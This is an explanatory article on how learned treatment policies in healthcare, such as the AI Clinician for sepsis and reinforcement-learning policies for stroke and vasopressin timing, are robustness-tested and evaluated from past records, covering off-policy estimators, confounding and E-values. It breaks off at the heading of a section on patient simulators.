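# Robustness Testing of Learned Decision Policies in Healthcare: Adversarial Manipulation, Edge Cases and Performance Decay

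## What a learned decision policy is and how its robustness is tested

A learned decision policy in healthcare is a rule, fitted to data, that turns information about a patient into an action, such as a dose, an alert or a prescription. Medicine also uses written rules, which anyone can read and dispute. For example, guidelines for sepsis (a severe infection that damages the organs) recommend aiming for a mean arterial pressure of 65 mmHg. A learned policy may consist of thousands of numbers that nobody wrote by hand, so reading it gives little idea of what will happen to a patient unlike those in the data. Robustness testing investigates this by changing the inputs, the patients or the setting and measuring how much worse the decisions get.

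### States, actions, rewards and value

In a simple hypothetical example, a nurse checks the blood pressure of a patient with sepsis every four hours. The *state* is the information on record at a decision point, here only whether pressure is low or adequate. The *action* is what the team does next, either starting a vasopressor (a drug that raises blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels) or waiting. The *reward* is a number that scores the result, such as +100 if the patient survives and −100 if the patient dies. A *policy* assigns an action to every state. Since this example has only two states, "start the drug when pressure is low, wait when it is adequate" is a complete policy.

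Suppose pressure is low at the first check. It recovers by the next check in 70% of patients who get the drug and 40% of those who don't. Patients whose pressure recovers have a 90% survival rate, and the others have a 60% survival rate. Starting the drug therefore gives an overall survival rate of 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.81 and an average reward of 81 − 19 = 62. Waiting gives a survival rate of 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.72 and an average reward of 72 − 28 = 44. These average rewards are the *policy values*.

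Real treatment runs over many steps, so the general definition adds up rewards along the way. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, a critique of the methods used to learn treatment policies, give the standard form:

v(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here s is the starting state, r₀, r₁, … are the rewards at successive steps, and E is the average over all the ways events could unfold while the team follows the policy. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. The 70% and 40% in the example are transition probabilities, the chances of moving from one state to another after a given action. The review *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care* likens them to a prognosis, which is a useful comparison as long as one remembers that this prognosis depends on the treatment.

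### The AI Clinician

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that fits a policy for a sequence of decisions to maximise total reward. Its best-known medical product is probably the AI Clinician, which suggests doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors for sepsis. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) built it and described it in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They trained it "offline", meaning that it learned only from past records and not by trying treatments on patients.

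The team started with 17,083 intensive-care admissions of patients with sepsis at a Boston teaching hospital. They divided up to 72 hours of each stay into 4-hour blocks and described each block by 48 variables, including age, vital signs, laboratory values and treatments received. A clustering algorithm called k-means then sorted similar blocks into 750 groups, each treated as one patient state. The policy suggests the same doses for all patients in a given state, however much they differ in ways the clustering ignored. The team also divided vasopressor dose into five levels (no drug and four dose ranges) and did the same for fluid volume, which gave the policy 25 possible actions.

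The team then counted how often patients in each state who received each action moved to each of the other states four hours later, and used these counts to calculate the transition probabilities. They excluded transitions seen fewer than five times, which confined the policy to treatments that clinicians had used with some regularity. The reward was +100 for survival at 90 days and −100 for death, and the discount factor was 0.99. Policy iteration, a standard algorithm, then found the action with the highest expected reward in each of the 750 states.

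Komorowski's team built 500 such models, each from a different random 80% of the Boston records, and kept the one with the best lower confidence bound on the remaining 20%. They then estimated its value on 79,073 admissions to 128 other American intensive-care units. The median estimate was 84.5 for the AI policy and 56.9 for the clinicians' own decisions. Ignoring discounting, that would mean roughly 92 survivors in a hundred against 78. A gap this large is itself a reason for suspicion, since according to the same paper a decade or more of new treatments for the disease had all failed to reduce deaths. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* describes several ways such estimates go wrong, including confounding and the choice of how to summarise a patient's history.

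Critics led by Jeter questioned several of these design choices, and the team responded in a second paper, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019). They reported that in 513 of the 750 states, clinicians had chosen the suggested action more than 5% of the time. They offered this as evidence of caution, which is partly right. But in the other 237 states, clinicians had chosen the suggested action at most 5% of the time, so the records provide little evidence of what would happen if they followed it.

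Researchers also disagreed about the reward. Jeter's group wanted more weight on short-term goals such as avoiding low blood pressure. Komorowski and colleagues replied that they had scored survival at 90 days because treatments that improve blood pressure, urine output or oxygenation can lead to worse long-term survival. Luo and colleagues, using much the same data, followed clinical advice and scored death in hospital instead, because a dose is more closely linked to that outcome. Both choices are defensible, but a policy's value can only be interpreted relative to the reward used to calculate it, and a policy that performs well under one reward may not do so under the other.

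### Three kinds of policy, and which are in use

The AI Clinician is a reinforcement-learning policy. It repeatedly chooses from a set of treatments, and its training takes into account the later consequences of each choice.

A risk predictor outputs only a probability, such as the chance that a patient will develop sepsis within a given number of hours. It becomes a policy when a hospital sets a threshold and ties an action to it, for instance "page the response team above 0.6". Changing the threshold creates a different policy with different failures, even if the predictor stays the same.

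For a language model, the state is the text it receives, which is the question and any part of the patient's record included with it. The action is the text it produces, which is advice or, if the system has access to ordering software, an order. Developers also train language models with reinforcement learning, but the reward is usually a rating of the answer and seldom a patient's outcome. Testers therefore usually start without an estimate, even a poor one, of how many patients would survive under the policy.

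In 2024, 71% of non-federal acute-care hospitals in the United States reported having predictive AI in their electronic records. Most of those hospitals used it to predict how inpatients would fare, and fewer than half used it to recommend treatments. Wide use does not guarantee quality, and the widely installed Epic sepsis model did poorly in independent validation, according to *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026).

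Language models quickly became routine advisers to clinicians. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* (October 2026) describes how 950,000 American physicians, physician assistants and nurse practitioners used OpenEvidence, an AI platform for clinical questions. Monthly users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026, and 51.9% of queries concerned clinical decisions. Clinicians often asked about areas outside their own specialty, where they are less likely to spot a wrong answer. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), over 80% of 1,692 physicians used AI at work, and nearly 40% used it to summarise research and standards of care. *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (Vaidya, November 2026) reports on another survey, in which many physicians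 used AI to make clinical decisions despite worries about its accuracy. Language models that act without a clinician's sign-off are much rarer, although Utah has begun pilots in AI prescribing.

Reinforcement-learning policies for drug dosing in intensive care are still at the research stage. In 2019, Komorowski and colleagues called their own system, the AI Clinician, "nowhere near ready" as a medical device. It has since moved closer to clinical use. *AI Clinician XP1*, a summary from the Health Research Authority, which approves research in Britain's National Health Service, describes a study in "shadow mode", where the system runs on hospital data but the doctors on duty do not see its output. A trial listing from Veeva, a software company, describes a follow-on study with the system running in real time at the bedside in four intensive-care units. Newer policies are mostly built and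 tested on past records, as the AI Clinician was at first. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning*, built a steroid-dosing policy from one set of past records and validated it on another. The 2026 review *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* recommends treating most such output as a source of hypotheses until prospective studies test it.

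### The five parts of a robustness test

Any robustness test has five parts: the policy, the set of changes that testers consider, the way they search that set, the outcome they measure, and the comparator. Researchers do not always state all five in published tests, and a result is hard to interpret when one is missing.

A risk predictor's policy includes the threshold and the response to an alert. For any system that gives advice, the policy arguably also includes the person who takes it. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023), 86 intensive-care doctors chose doses for patients shown on a screen, sometimes after seeing a suggestion from the AI Clinician. For the same patients, the suggestion moved the fluid dose by an average of 90 ml an hour compared with no suggestion. Showing what other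 doctors had prescribed moved it by 70 ml an hour, which was not statistically significant. Neither an explanation of the AI's suggestion nor a doctor's general attitude to AI made a substantial difference. A bad suggestion would therefore probably affect some patients' doses, though by less than if doctors followed it fully, and a test of the algorithm alone would not measure that effect.

The changes used to test robustness differ by who or what causes them. For example, a dosing policy might receive a mean arterial pressure reading of 50 mmHg.

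- Someone may have altered the number on its way from the monitor. That is manipulation, and there is a person behind it who chose the change because it does damage. A small change to an input, chosen to cause an error, is an adversarial perturbation; tampering with the data behind the policy or its evaluation is data poisoning.
- The number may be right and the patient unusual. Nobody has interfered with anything. The records just contain few people like this, which makes it a rare case.
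- The unit may have bought monitors that read 8 mmHg lower than the old ones. This is distribution shift, an impersonal change in patients, instruments or practice that touches many patients at once and tends to last. If only the mix of inputs changes, the term is covariate shift. If the relation between inputs and outcome changes over time, it is concept drift.

The right test depends on the cause of the failure. For manipulation, testers look for the most harmful change an attacker could make, because the attacker decides how often it happens. Rare cases barely affect average performance, so testers have to search for the dangerous ones. Distribution shift changes the average itself, and the practical concern is whether anyone notices.

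The dispute over the AI Clinician included a rare case. Jeter's group showed the doses their own model suggested for a patient whose doctors had tolerated a blood pressure of 50 mmHg for more than ten hours. Komorowski and colleagues replied that one hand-picked patient, run through a different model, proves nothing about theirs, that outliers are always to be expected, and that this patient perhaps did not belong in the training data. Their reply is a fair defence of average performance but a much weaker defence of robustness, because such patients can still arrive in the unit even if the developers have removed all similar cases from the data.

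Excluding data also affects which changes a test covers, though less visibly. The AI Clinician was evaluated on other hospitals to test it against distribution shift, but the team first removed 331 of 459 intensive-care units because their data were too poor. This was reasonable, since many hospitals did not record the running rate of infusion pumps, and prescriptions for a single vasopressor, norepinephrine, appeared under more than 10,000 free-text labels. The evaluation therefore tested how the policy handles a move to other well-documented units, but not to poorly documented ones.

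Testers can search for failures by drawing changes at random, replaying a later year's records, working through a list written by experts, or running an optimiser to find the most damaging change. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, tested the AI Clinician on hazard scenarios, which pair patient states with actions that experts judge dangerous in those states. The evaluation on other hospitals used one fixed sample, with no search. A failure found by any method is real under the test's conditions, but finding none may only mean that the search was weak.

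**The outcome** can be policy value, a count of dangerous actions, or the accuracy of a prediction. The last two sub-sections discuss how to choose among them.

A learned policy can be judged better or worse only against a reference point, usually current care or a simple rule. Jeter's group found that in most model runs a policy of never giving either drug scored higher than the clinicians. Komorowski and colleagues explained this as a side effect of the estimator, which in this case keeps only patients who received no drugs, and those are the healthiest. They argued that the same effect could not explain the AI policy's score, because that policy calls for more vasopressor than clinicians gave. The explanation is plausible, but it also means that the estimator can inflate a policy's score for reasons unrelated to its merit. Luo and colleagues later ran more than 17,000 evaluation experiments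 on sepsis data and found that, under some evaluation methods and reward designs, policies that chose at random beat reinforcement learning. Many published studies had left out such baselines, without which a high score is close to uninterpretable.

### Accuracy measures for risk predictors

Testers of risk predictors mostly report four numbers. Suppose a sepsis alert runs on 1,000 patients, of whom 50 develop sepsis. The alert fires for 40 of those 50 and for 95 of the other 950.

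*Sensitivity* is the share of patients with the outcome who trigger an alert, here 40 of 50, or 80%. *Specificity* is the share of patients without the outcome who do not trigger one, here 855 of 950, or 90%. *Positive predictive value* is the share of alerts that are correct, here 40 of 135, or about 30%. This last measure affects nurses and doctors most directly, because it determines what share of the alerts they answer are false.

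If the same alert is used on a ward where only 10 patients in 1,000 develop sepsis, and its sensitivity and specificity stay the same, it fires correctly for 8 patients and wrongly for 99. Its positive predictive value drops to about 7%. The predictor still distinguishes patients who develop sepsis from those who don't as well as before, but the lower rate of sepsis is enough to turn a tolerable alert into one that staff learn to ignore.

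The fourth number, *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who does not, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. Because AUROC depends only on the ranking, it can fail to reflect serious failures in use. If a software fault halves every score, AUROC stays the same, but an alert with a threshold of 0.6 never fires again because no score can exceed 0.5.

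All four describe how well the scores or alerts match what happened to patients. None is a policy value, because whether an alert helps a patient depends on the treatment that follows it.

### Average value, worst-case value and harm rate

Even when the policy and reward are fixed, different ways of summarizing a test as one number can lead to different conclusions. An invented example compares two fluid policies for sepsis. Policy A gives a large dose, which helps most patients but hurts those with heart failure. Policy B gives a small dose, which helps everybody a little. At the hospital where the developers built the policies, 10% of patients have heart failure. All values are survivors per 100 patients.

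| | Policy A | Policy B | Usual care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients without heart failure | 90 | 83 | 80 |
| Patients with heart failure | 60 | 83 | 80 |
| Average value at the home hospital | 87 | 83 | 80 |
| Worst-case value, heart failure between 5% and 20% | 84 | 83 | 80 |
| Worst-case value, heart failure between 5% and 50% | 75 | 83 | 80 |
| Harm rate against usual care, margin of 5 points | 10% | 0% | – |

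A has the higher average value, by four survivors per hundred patients. The harm rate is the share of patients who do worse than under the comparator by more than a set margin. B does better on this measure because the chance of survival for every patient with heart failure is 20 percentage points lower under A. Worst-case value is the lowest value across a stated collection of possible worlds, called the ambiguity set. Here the worlds are hospitals with different shares of heart failure, and the ranking depends on how many the tester includes. A stays ahead up to a share of about 23% and falls behind above that, so a tester could easily choose the set to publish either result.

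The harm rate also depends on the choice of margin and comparator. With a margin of 25 points instead of 5, Policy A counts as harming nobody. A might look harmless at any margin against a comparator that does even worse in heart failure, such as one that withholds fluid from patients who need it. The harm rate is also the hardest of the three to measure, because each real patient receives only one treatment and nobody sees how they would have fared under the other. Testers have to compare estimated risks, as the table does, or use a simulator, where the same virtual patient can receive both treatments.

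## Estimating a policy's value from past patient records

The most direct and convincing way to evaluate a learned policy is to treat patients with it and count how many survive, but for most policies this isn't possible. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?* (Lu, Shahn and colleagues, 2020) points out that a randomised trial can be prohibitively expensive, and also unethical if the policy may be unsafe. Hospitals also want evidence about a policy before they use it on patients, which a trial can't provide.

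Off-policy evaluation is the usual way around this. It estimates a new policy's value from records that a different policy, called the behaviour policy, produced. In hospital data, the behaviour policy is whatever the clinicians did. The AI Clinician's score of 84.5 was such an estimate.

### Reweighting the patients who happened to match

Some patients in the records received the treatment that the new policy would have chosen. Importance sampling uses them as stand-ins for everyone else, and gives more weight to those whose treatment was unusual. The weighted version, which Komorowski and colleagues used for the AI Clinician, is

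V_WIS = Σᵢ ρᵢGᵢ / Σᵢ ρᵢ, where ρᵢ = ∏ₜ π(aₜ|sₜ) / π_b(aₜ|sₜ)

Gᵢ is the total discounted reward of patient i. π(a|s) is the probability that the new policy chooses action a in state s, and π_b(a|s) is the probability that clinicians chose it. The weight ρᵢ is the product of the ratios π(a|s)/π_b(a|s) over all of the patient's decision points. Suppose the policy always starts a vasopressor when blood pressure is low, and clinicians do so a quarter of the time. A patient who got the drug then has a ratio of 1/0.25 = 4 at that step, while one who didn't has a ratio of 0 and drops out of the calculation.

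Because of this multiplication, few records match the policy at every step. If clinicians chose the policy's action half the time at each of 10 steps, the probability that a patient's treatment matched the policy throughout is (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, which leaves about 10 patients out of 10,000. If 8 of them survive, the estimated value on a ±100 scale is 60, and if 7 survive, it is 40. A single death therefore changes the estimate by 20 points, while the AI Clinician's entire reported advantage was about 28. A 72-hour stay in 4-hour blocks has 18 steps, and at the same rate of agreement, we would expect less than one full match among 79,073 admissions.

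Testers measure this loss with the effective sample size, (Σρᵢ)² / Σρᵢ², where ρᵢ is the weight of patient i. If 100 patients have equal weights, they count as 100 patients, but if one has a weight of 1,000 and the other 99 have a weight of 1, they count as about 1.2. A common rule of thumb is that the effective sample size should be at least 10% of the original sample.

Weighted importance sampling also fails when clinicians never took the policy's action in some state, because the records contain no such patients to reweight. The tester has to estimate π_b by fitting a model of clinicians' behaviour, since clinicians don't record the probability with which they chose a dose. Small errors in that model multiply over the steps, just as the ratios do.

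### Modelling the outcome instead

Fitted Q-evaluation avoids the weights by learning a function Q(s,a), the expected total reward if the team takes action a in state s and follows the new policy from then on. It starts with Q₀ = 0 and repeats one regression many times over all recorded steps:

Qₖ₊₁ = the function f that minimises Σ [ r + γ Σₐ′ π(a′|s′) Qₖ(s′,a′) − f(s,a) ]²

Here r is the recorded reward and s′ the state that followed. The first pass estimates the immediate reward, and each later pass includes rewards from one step further ahead. The policy's estimated value is the average of Σₐ π(a|s₀) Q(s₀,a) over the patients' starting states s₀. The method works better for long stays because it uses every recorded step, including those from patients whose treatment later departed from the policy.

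The drawback is that Q must be extrapolated where the records lack data. If clinicians rarely gave a large dose to patients in some state, the regression estimates its value from other patients, and each further pass builds on that estimate. The method also assumes that the chosen type of function can represent the true values, which is hard to check.

A shortcut, direct Q-evaluation, takes the policy's value from the Q-function that the learning algorithm built during training. This is much worse because the algorithm chose actions for their high estimated values, some of which were high only by mistake.

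The doubly robust estimator combines the model with the weights. Luo and colleagues give the form that researchers use for treatment policies, which works backwards from each patient's last step:

V_DR(t) = V̂(sₜ) + ρₜ [ rₜ + γV_DR(t+1) − Q̂(sₜ,aₜ) ]

V̂ and Q̂ come from the model, and ρₜ is the ratio for a single step. The bracket measures the error in the model's prediction. In a large sample, the estimate is accurate if either the model or the weights are right, because a correct model's errors average out to zero even with wrong weights, and correct weights allow the bracket to correct a wrong model. The estimator has no such guarantee when both are somewhat wrong, which is probably the normal case in hospital records. Very large ratios also make it as noisy as importance sampling.

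### What the record leaves out

All three methods assume that the recorded state contains everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome. But a doctor at the bedside sees more than the record contains. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) says the core identification problem in acute care is that the sickest patients get different treatment for reasons that the record only partly captures.

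An invented example shows how much this can distort an estimate. A hundred patients have identical records, but 50 of them look grey and clammy, and nobody writes that down. Of these 50, 60% would survive with a vasopressor and 50% without it. Of the 50 who look well, 95% would survive with the drug and 90% without it. Doctors give the drug to 40 of the ill-looking patients and 10 of the others. Recorded survival is then 67% with the drug and 82% without it, so the drug appears harmful, even though treating all 100 patients would give 77.5% survival and treating none would give 70%. Adding more patients would make the estimate more precise but would not correct it.

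*Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* describes policies from early work on sepsis that tended to recommend minimal treatment for patients with the most severe organ failure. Nearly all such patients had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so the records contained many deaths after aggressive treatment but no evidence that minimal treatment was worse. Liu, Greenstein and colleagues (2021), in *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis*, found the same bias against aggressive treatment and reduced it with a method they call subspace learning.

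Since nobody can adjust for a variable that nobody recorded, researchers ask instead how strong it would have to be. The E-value answers this for a risk ratio RR above 1 (for a protective effect, one first takes the reciprocal):

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

The E-value is the smallest risk ratio that an unmeasured factor would need to have with both the treatment and the outcome to fully explain the result. An observed risk ratio of 2 has an E-value of about 3.4, so only a strong unmeasured factor could explain it fully. A risk ratio of 1.1 has an E-value of about 1.4, and many factors that doctors notice are that strong.

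### A gain that vanished in a stroke registry

*Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) is the most thorough recent demonstration of how these estimates mislead. It evaluates a policy that chose among six combinations of anti-clotting drugs and statins for stroke patients at two points, the acute phase and discharge. Rhee, who works for the South Korean medical AI company JLK, ran the evaluation as a diagnostic exercise and did not plan to deploy the policy. The data came from a registry of 129,033 stroke patients at 20 South Korean hospitals, and the main analysis covered 44,894 patients who were admitted after a guideline change in 2018 and whose disability at three months was known.

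The standard reward was based on the modified Rankin Scale, which runs from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death). The score was divided by six and its sign reversed, with an added penalty for death and a small bonus for near-complete recovery. One point on the scale, the smallest difference Rhee counts as clinically important, is worth 0.167.

Rhee first trained five families of algorithm on a common reward. None showed a gain over the physicians, and one, implicit Q-learning, did worse. Rhee then varied the reward while using a single algorithm, conservative Q-learning, which deliberately underestimates the value of actions with little support in the data. Rhee defined 14 reward designs, and the argument depends on six of them. All the estimates below come from fitted Q-evaluation.

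| Reward | Patients | Estimated gain over physicians | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disability at three months | 44,894 | +0.0069 | 0.048 |
| The same, plus a penalty for early deterioration | 44,894 | +0.0101 | 0.0002 |
| Disability at three months, minus predicted disability | 44,894 | +0.0033 | 0.132 |
| The same, plus the deterioration penalty minus its prediction | 44,894 | +0.0025 | 0.291 |
| Disability at one year | 35,744 | +0.0133 | 0.001 |
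| Disability at one year, minus predicted disability | 35,744 | −0.0004 | 0.843 |

The penalty applied to patients who worsened by at least four points on a standard stroke severity score within 72 hours. With this penalty, the result looked publishable and, unlike the first result, would remain statistically significant after correction for the 14 rewards tried. But the effect was very small, about 0.06 of a point on the disability scale.

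Rhee's explanation is that disability at three months mostly reflects how severe the stroke was on arrival. Severely ill patients get different treatment and end up more disabled, and the estimate counts part of that pattern as a benefit of the policy. Rhee calls this reward-embedded confounding. To remove it, Rhee trained a separate model to predict each patient's disability without using the treatments, and rewarded the policy only for the difference between actual and predicted disability. The model explained 70% of the variation in disability. The remaining gain, 0.0025, is 1.5% of the smallest important difference and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

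Rhee also changed the two parts of the reward separately. Adjusting only the final disability score lowered the estimate from +0.0101 to −0.0065, and adjusting the deterioration penalty as well raised it to +0.0025. Rhee confusingly reports the first step as 218.6% of the net change. An estimate that swings this far when one part of the reward changes is unstable.

Methods from outside reinforcement learning gave similar results. The same adjustment removed 75% of the apparent effect in a comparison of predicted outcomes with and without statins. An analysis of 32,583 patients found no significant reduction in repeat ischaemic strokes in any treatment comparison. The adjustment may also have removed some of the real benefit, up to 27% by Rhee's bound. Correcting for that gives a gain of about 0.0045, which is still very small.

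The drop in the estimated gain from +0.0101 to +0.0025 is good evidence against acting on the original estimate, but weaker evidence about what was wrong with it. Both policies start with the same patients, so subtracting a prediction made from admission data lowers both values equally and leaves the true gap between them unchanged. If the estimated gap changes anyway, the cause could be fitting error, a different policy learned from the new reward, or the loss of the death penalty and recovery bonus, which the adjusted reward leaves out. Rhee describes the prediction model's inputs as admission data, but the appendix's count of variables suggests that they include disability at discharge, which treatment can affect.

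The study also shows how estimators can fail in practice. Although there were only two decision points, the effective sample size was 93.6 patients out of 44,894, or 0.21%. Physicians had given some of the six strategies to very few patients (anticoagulants alone to 2.5%), and the largest weight was 9.8 × 10¹⁴. Even with the weights capped at 10, a doubly robust estimate differed from fitted Q-evaluation by 0.055, eight times the gain in question. Direct Q-evaluation gave values 5 to 131 times higher than fitted Q-evaluation across about 450 training runs. Rhee chose fitted Q-evaluation as the least problematic option.

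The E-value for the gain of 0.0101 was high, at 18.37, but it did not help. Rhee points out that an E-value concerns missing variables and gives no protection against a flaw in the reward. A gain in policy value is also not a risk ratio, so Rhee converted it by taking the exponential of the gain divided by its standard error. The resulting E-value therefore measures precision more than strength, and Rhee's alternative standard errors give E-values of 36 and 302 for the same gain.

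Rhee proposes a checklist of six steps for studies of this kind:

1. Report fitted Q-evaluation, and don't interpret direct Q-values alone if they are at least twice as large.
2. Check that the effective sample size is at least 10%.
3. Calculate an E-value.
4. Repeat the evaluation with predicted prognosis subtracted from the reward.
5. Compare with causal methods from outside reinforcement learning.
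6. Check whether subgroup results are stable.

The original AI Clinician paper and two later ones that Rhee reviewed did not report fitted Q-evaluation. Nobody has yet tested the checklist on data from outside this registry. The registry was an odd choice for developing it because 98.3% of the state variables did not change between the two decision points, so there was little sequence to optimise.

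### Design choices, random seeds and the choice of estimator

Rhee varied the reward, but a tester could vary almost any part of the setup. Lu and colleagues had already tested several other choices in 2020, when they learned sepsis treatment policies from the records of 7,956 patients using a type of deep Q-network that was then state of the art. They varied whether the state included past treatments, whether time was divided into one-hour or four-hour blocks, the reward's time horizon, and which of two similar neural networks summarised the patient's history. They also varied the random seed, the arbitrary number that sets the network's starting point. They found that the learned policy was sensitive to every one of these changes.

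Some of that is reasonable, since the next dose ought to depend on whether a patient has already had several litres of fluid. But a random seed has no medical meaning, so if changing it changes the recommended dose for the same patient, at least one of the recommendations is partly due to chance. There was no ground truth to show which version was best.

A policy's estimated value can depend as much on the estimator as on the policy. In one comparison by Luo and colleagues, the reward was based on a standard early-warning score and death in hospital, so all values were negative and higher was better. Under weighted importance sampling, choosing doses at random scored −3.84, better than the clinicians' recorded average of −4.39 and three of the four reinforcement-learning algorithms. Always giving the maximum dose of both drugs scored −4.62, second worst of the ten policies. Under the doubly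 robust estimator, that same policy scored −0.19 and ranked second best. Someone who chose the estimator after seeing the results could therefore have recommended very different policies.

None of these comparisons shows which estimator was most accurate, because the policies' real values were unknown. A simulator allows those values to be measured. In *EpiCare* (2024), Hargrave, Spaeth and Grosenick built a simulator for long courses of treatment, with randomly generated diseases, hidden disease states and 16 possible treatments. They trained seven kinds of policy for each of eight simulated diseases on data from a simulated randomised trial, estimated each policy's value from 131,072 further patient episodes, and then ran the policy in the simulator to get its real value.

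The estimates were good for policies that stayed close to the behaviour policy and worst for policies that did something new, which are the ones people would want to evaluate. Weighted importance sampling had a typical error of 2.3 points for a policy that simply imitated the behaviour policy, 10.7 for conservative Q-learning, and between 35 and 61 for three others. Conservative Q-learning was the best policy overall, with a true value of about 79 on the first disease. A simple regression model of the rewards was off by 106 points for conservative Q-learning, more than the policy's entire value.

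Hargrave and colleagues tested five estimators but not fitted Q-evaluation or the doubly robust estimator, either of which might have done better. Conditions were otherwise mostly favorable. Treatment was random, which rules out unmeasured confounding, and there were far more data than in real trials of treatment sequences, the largest of which had 2,876 patients. With fewer than 256 patients, one of the better algorithms, a deep Q-network, did worse than random treatment, and no algorithm beat simulated standard care until it had data from 2,048 patients.

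### Building a policy that can be evaluated

If estimates are reliable only near the behaviour policy, one response is to keep the learned policy close to it. *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea* (Lee, Tang and colleagues, 2025) does this with a pipeline called PROP-RL, applied to 36,570 hospital stays in Michigan. All the patients had needed oxygen in their first day, and the decision each day was whether to give loop diuretics, drugs that remove excess fluid through the kidneys.

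The pipeline first splits the development data at random in ten different ways. It then groups patients into states, tuning the grouping across the splits, and estimates how often clinicians gave the drug in each state. Next, it trains many candidate policies, with constraints against actions that clinicians rarely took, and picks the settings that perform best across all ten splits while meeting a minimum effective sample size. Last, it tests the final policy once on data from a later year.

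Before that final test, the policy defers to the clinician in states where neither action makes much difference to the estimated outcome. It deferred in 36 of the 60 states and recommended what most clinicians already did in another 22. It differed from the majority in only two states, where it always recommended the drug and clinicians gave it about a third of the time.

On 6,805 stays from 2019, the estimated death rate fell from 6.2% to 5.7%, though the interval for the reduction just touches zero. Among the 2,152 stays that passed through one of the two disputed states, it fell from 3.8% to 2.2%. The effective sample sizes were 3,168 and 550, much larger than in the stroke registry. When Lee and colleagues removed deferral from the pipeline, no candidate policy reached the minimum effective sample size. When they kept deferral but used only one data split and one fixed grouping, the worst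 resulting policy had an estimated death rate of 7.5%, higher than the clinicians'.

This improvement in method makes the estimate much less noisy but not less biased. Patients in the two disputed states were somewhat older and had mild kidney impairment, and doctors may well withhold diuretics from such patients because of something they see at the bedside. If the patients who got the drug were healthier, the estimate would favour the drug in these two states. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that unmeasured confounding may remain, and regard the result as a reason for a prospective study.

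### Vasopressin timing and the OVISS study

The most prominent recent estimate of this kind concerns septic shock, in which a patient with sepsis needs drugs called vasopressors to maintain blood pressure. Doctors usually start with norepinephrine and may add vasopressin. It is unclear when to add vasopressin, but guidelines suggest doing so when the norepinephrine dose is about 0.25 to 0.50 micrograms per kilogram per minute, according to the review *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock*.

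In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (2025), the OVISS study, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues trained a reinforcement-learning policy to decide when to start vasopressin in septic shock. The study used records of 14,453 patients from 232 hospitals. According to a 2025 summary by the European Society of Intensive Care Medicine (ESICM), also titled *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, 3,608 patients from five Californian hospitals formed the training set and another 10,217 came from outside datasets. The policy recommended vasopressin for 87% of patients, while clinicians had given it to 31%. Lesnick, summarising the study for JournalFeed, adds that the policy recommended starting it earlier (a median of 4 hours into shock against 5) and at a lower norepinephrine dose (0.20 against 0.37). Patients whose treatment agreed with the policy had lower odds of dying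 in hospital (adjusted odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91).

Because death is common in septic shock, an odds ratio of 0.81 corresponds to a risk ratio of roughly 0.90, which gives an E-value of 1.46 by the formula above. The same calculation gives about 1.27 for the upper end of the confidence interval, 0.91. A hidden factor that made both vasopressin and survival about 1.5 times as likely could therefore account for the whole benefit, and a weaker one could make it statistically insignificant.

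*ABC’S of AI* (Murray, Bauer and colleagues, 2026), a guide for clinicians that uses OVISS as its worked example, names some candidates that the data did not capture: which antibiotics patients got first, the results of bacterial cultures, and whether surgeons had dealt with the source of the infection. All of these affect survival and plausibly correlate with attentive care in general.

They also objected to the reward, which subtracted 20 for a death and added 1 for each reduction in norepinephrine dose, so enough small reductions could outweigh a death. The simple rules used for comparison were weak. One, for example, started vasopressin only above a norepinephrine dose of 0.7, when current guidance would suggest something nearer 0.25. Few doctors would defend such a rule, so beating it is little evidence that anyone needs the learned policy. The benefit was also larger than expected from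 trials, since pooled randomised trials of vasopressin and similar drugs give a risk ratio for death of 0.95, with an interval from 0.87 to 1.04.

That last objection is weaker than it looks, because the trials mostly tested whether to give the drug, while OVISS is about when and to whom. Murray and colleagues cite subgroup results from an earlier trial suggesting that timing matters, and they praise the external validation and the many sensitivity analyses. But validation in more hospitals doesn't address confounding if doctors in all of them respond to the same unrecorded signs. Natalie Achamallah, an intensive-care physician quoted in CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, cautioned that OVISS does not show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do.

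A randomised trial can settle part of this. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* describes VASSPR, in which whole hospitals alternate between starting vasopressin at a norepinephrine-equivalent dose of 0.1 and starting it at 0.4. Both thresholds are within the range of usual practice, so the trial is far easier to justify than a trial of an untried policy. If the lower threshold does not reduce deaths, the OVISS estimate will be hard to believe. If it does, the case for earlier vasopressin will be much stronger. But a hospital could then simply adopt the lower threshold, and the trial would not show whether the learned policy adds anything to it.

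## Stress tests in patient simulators

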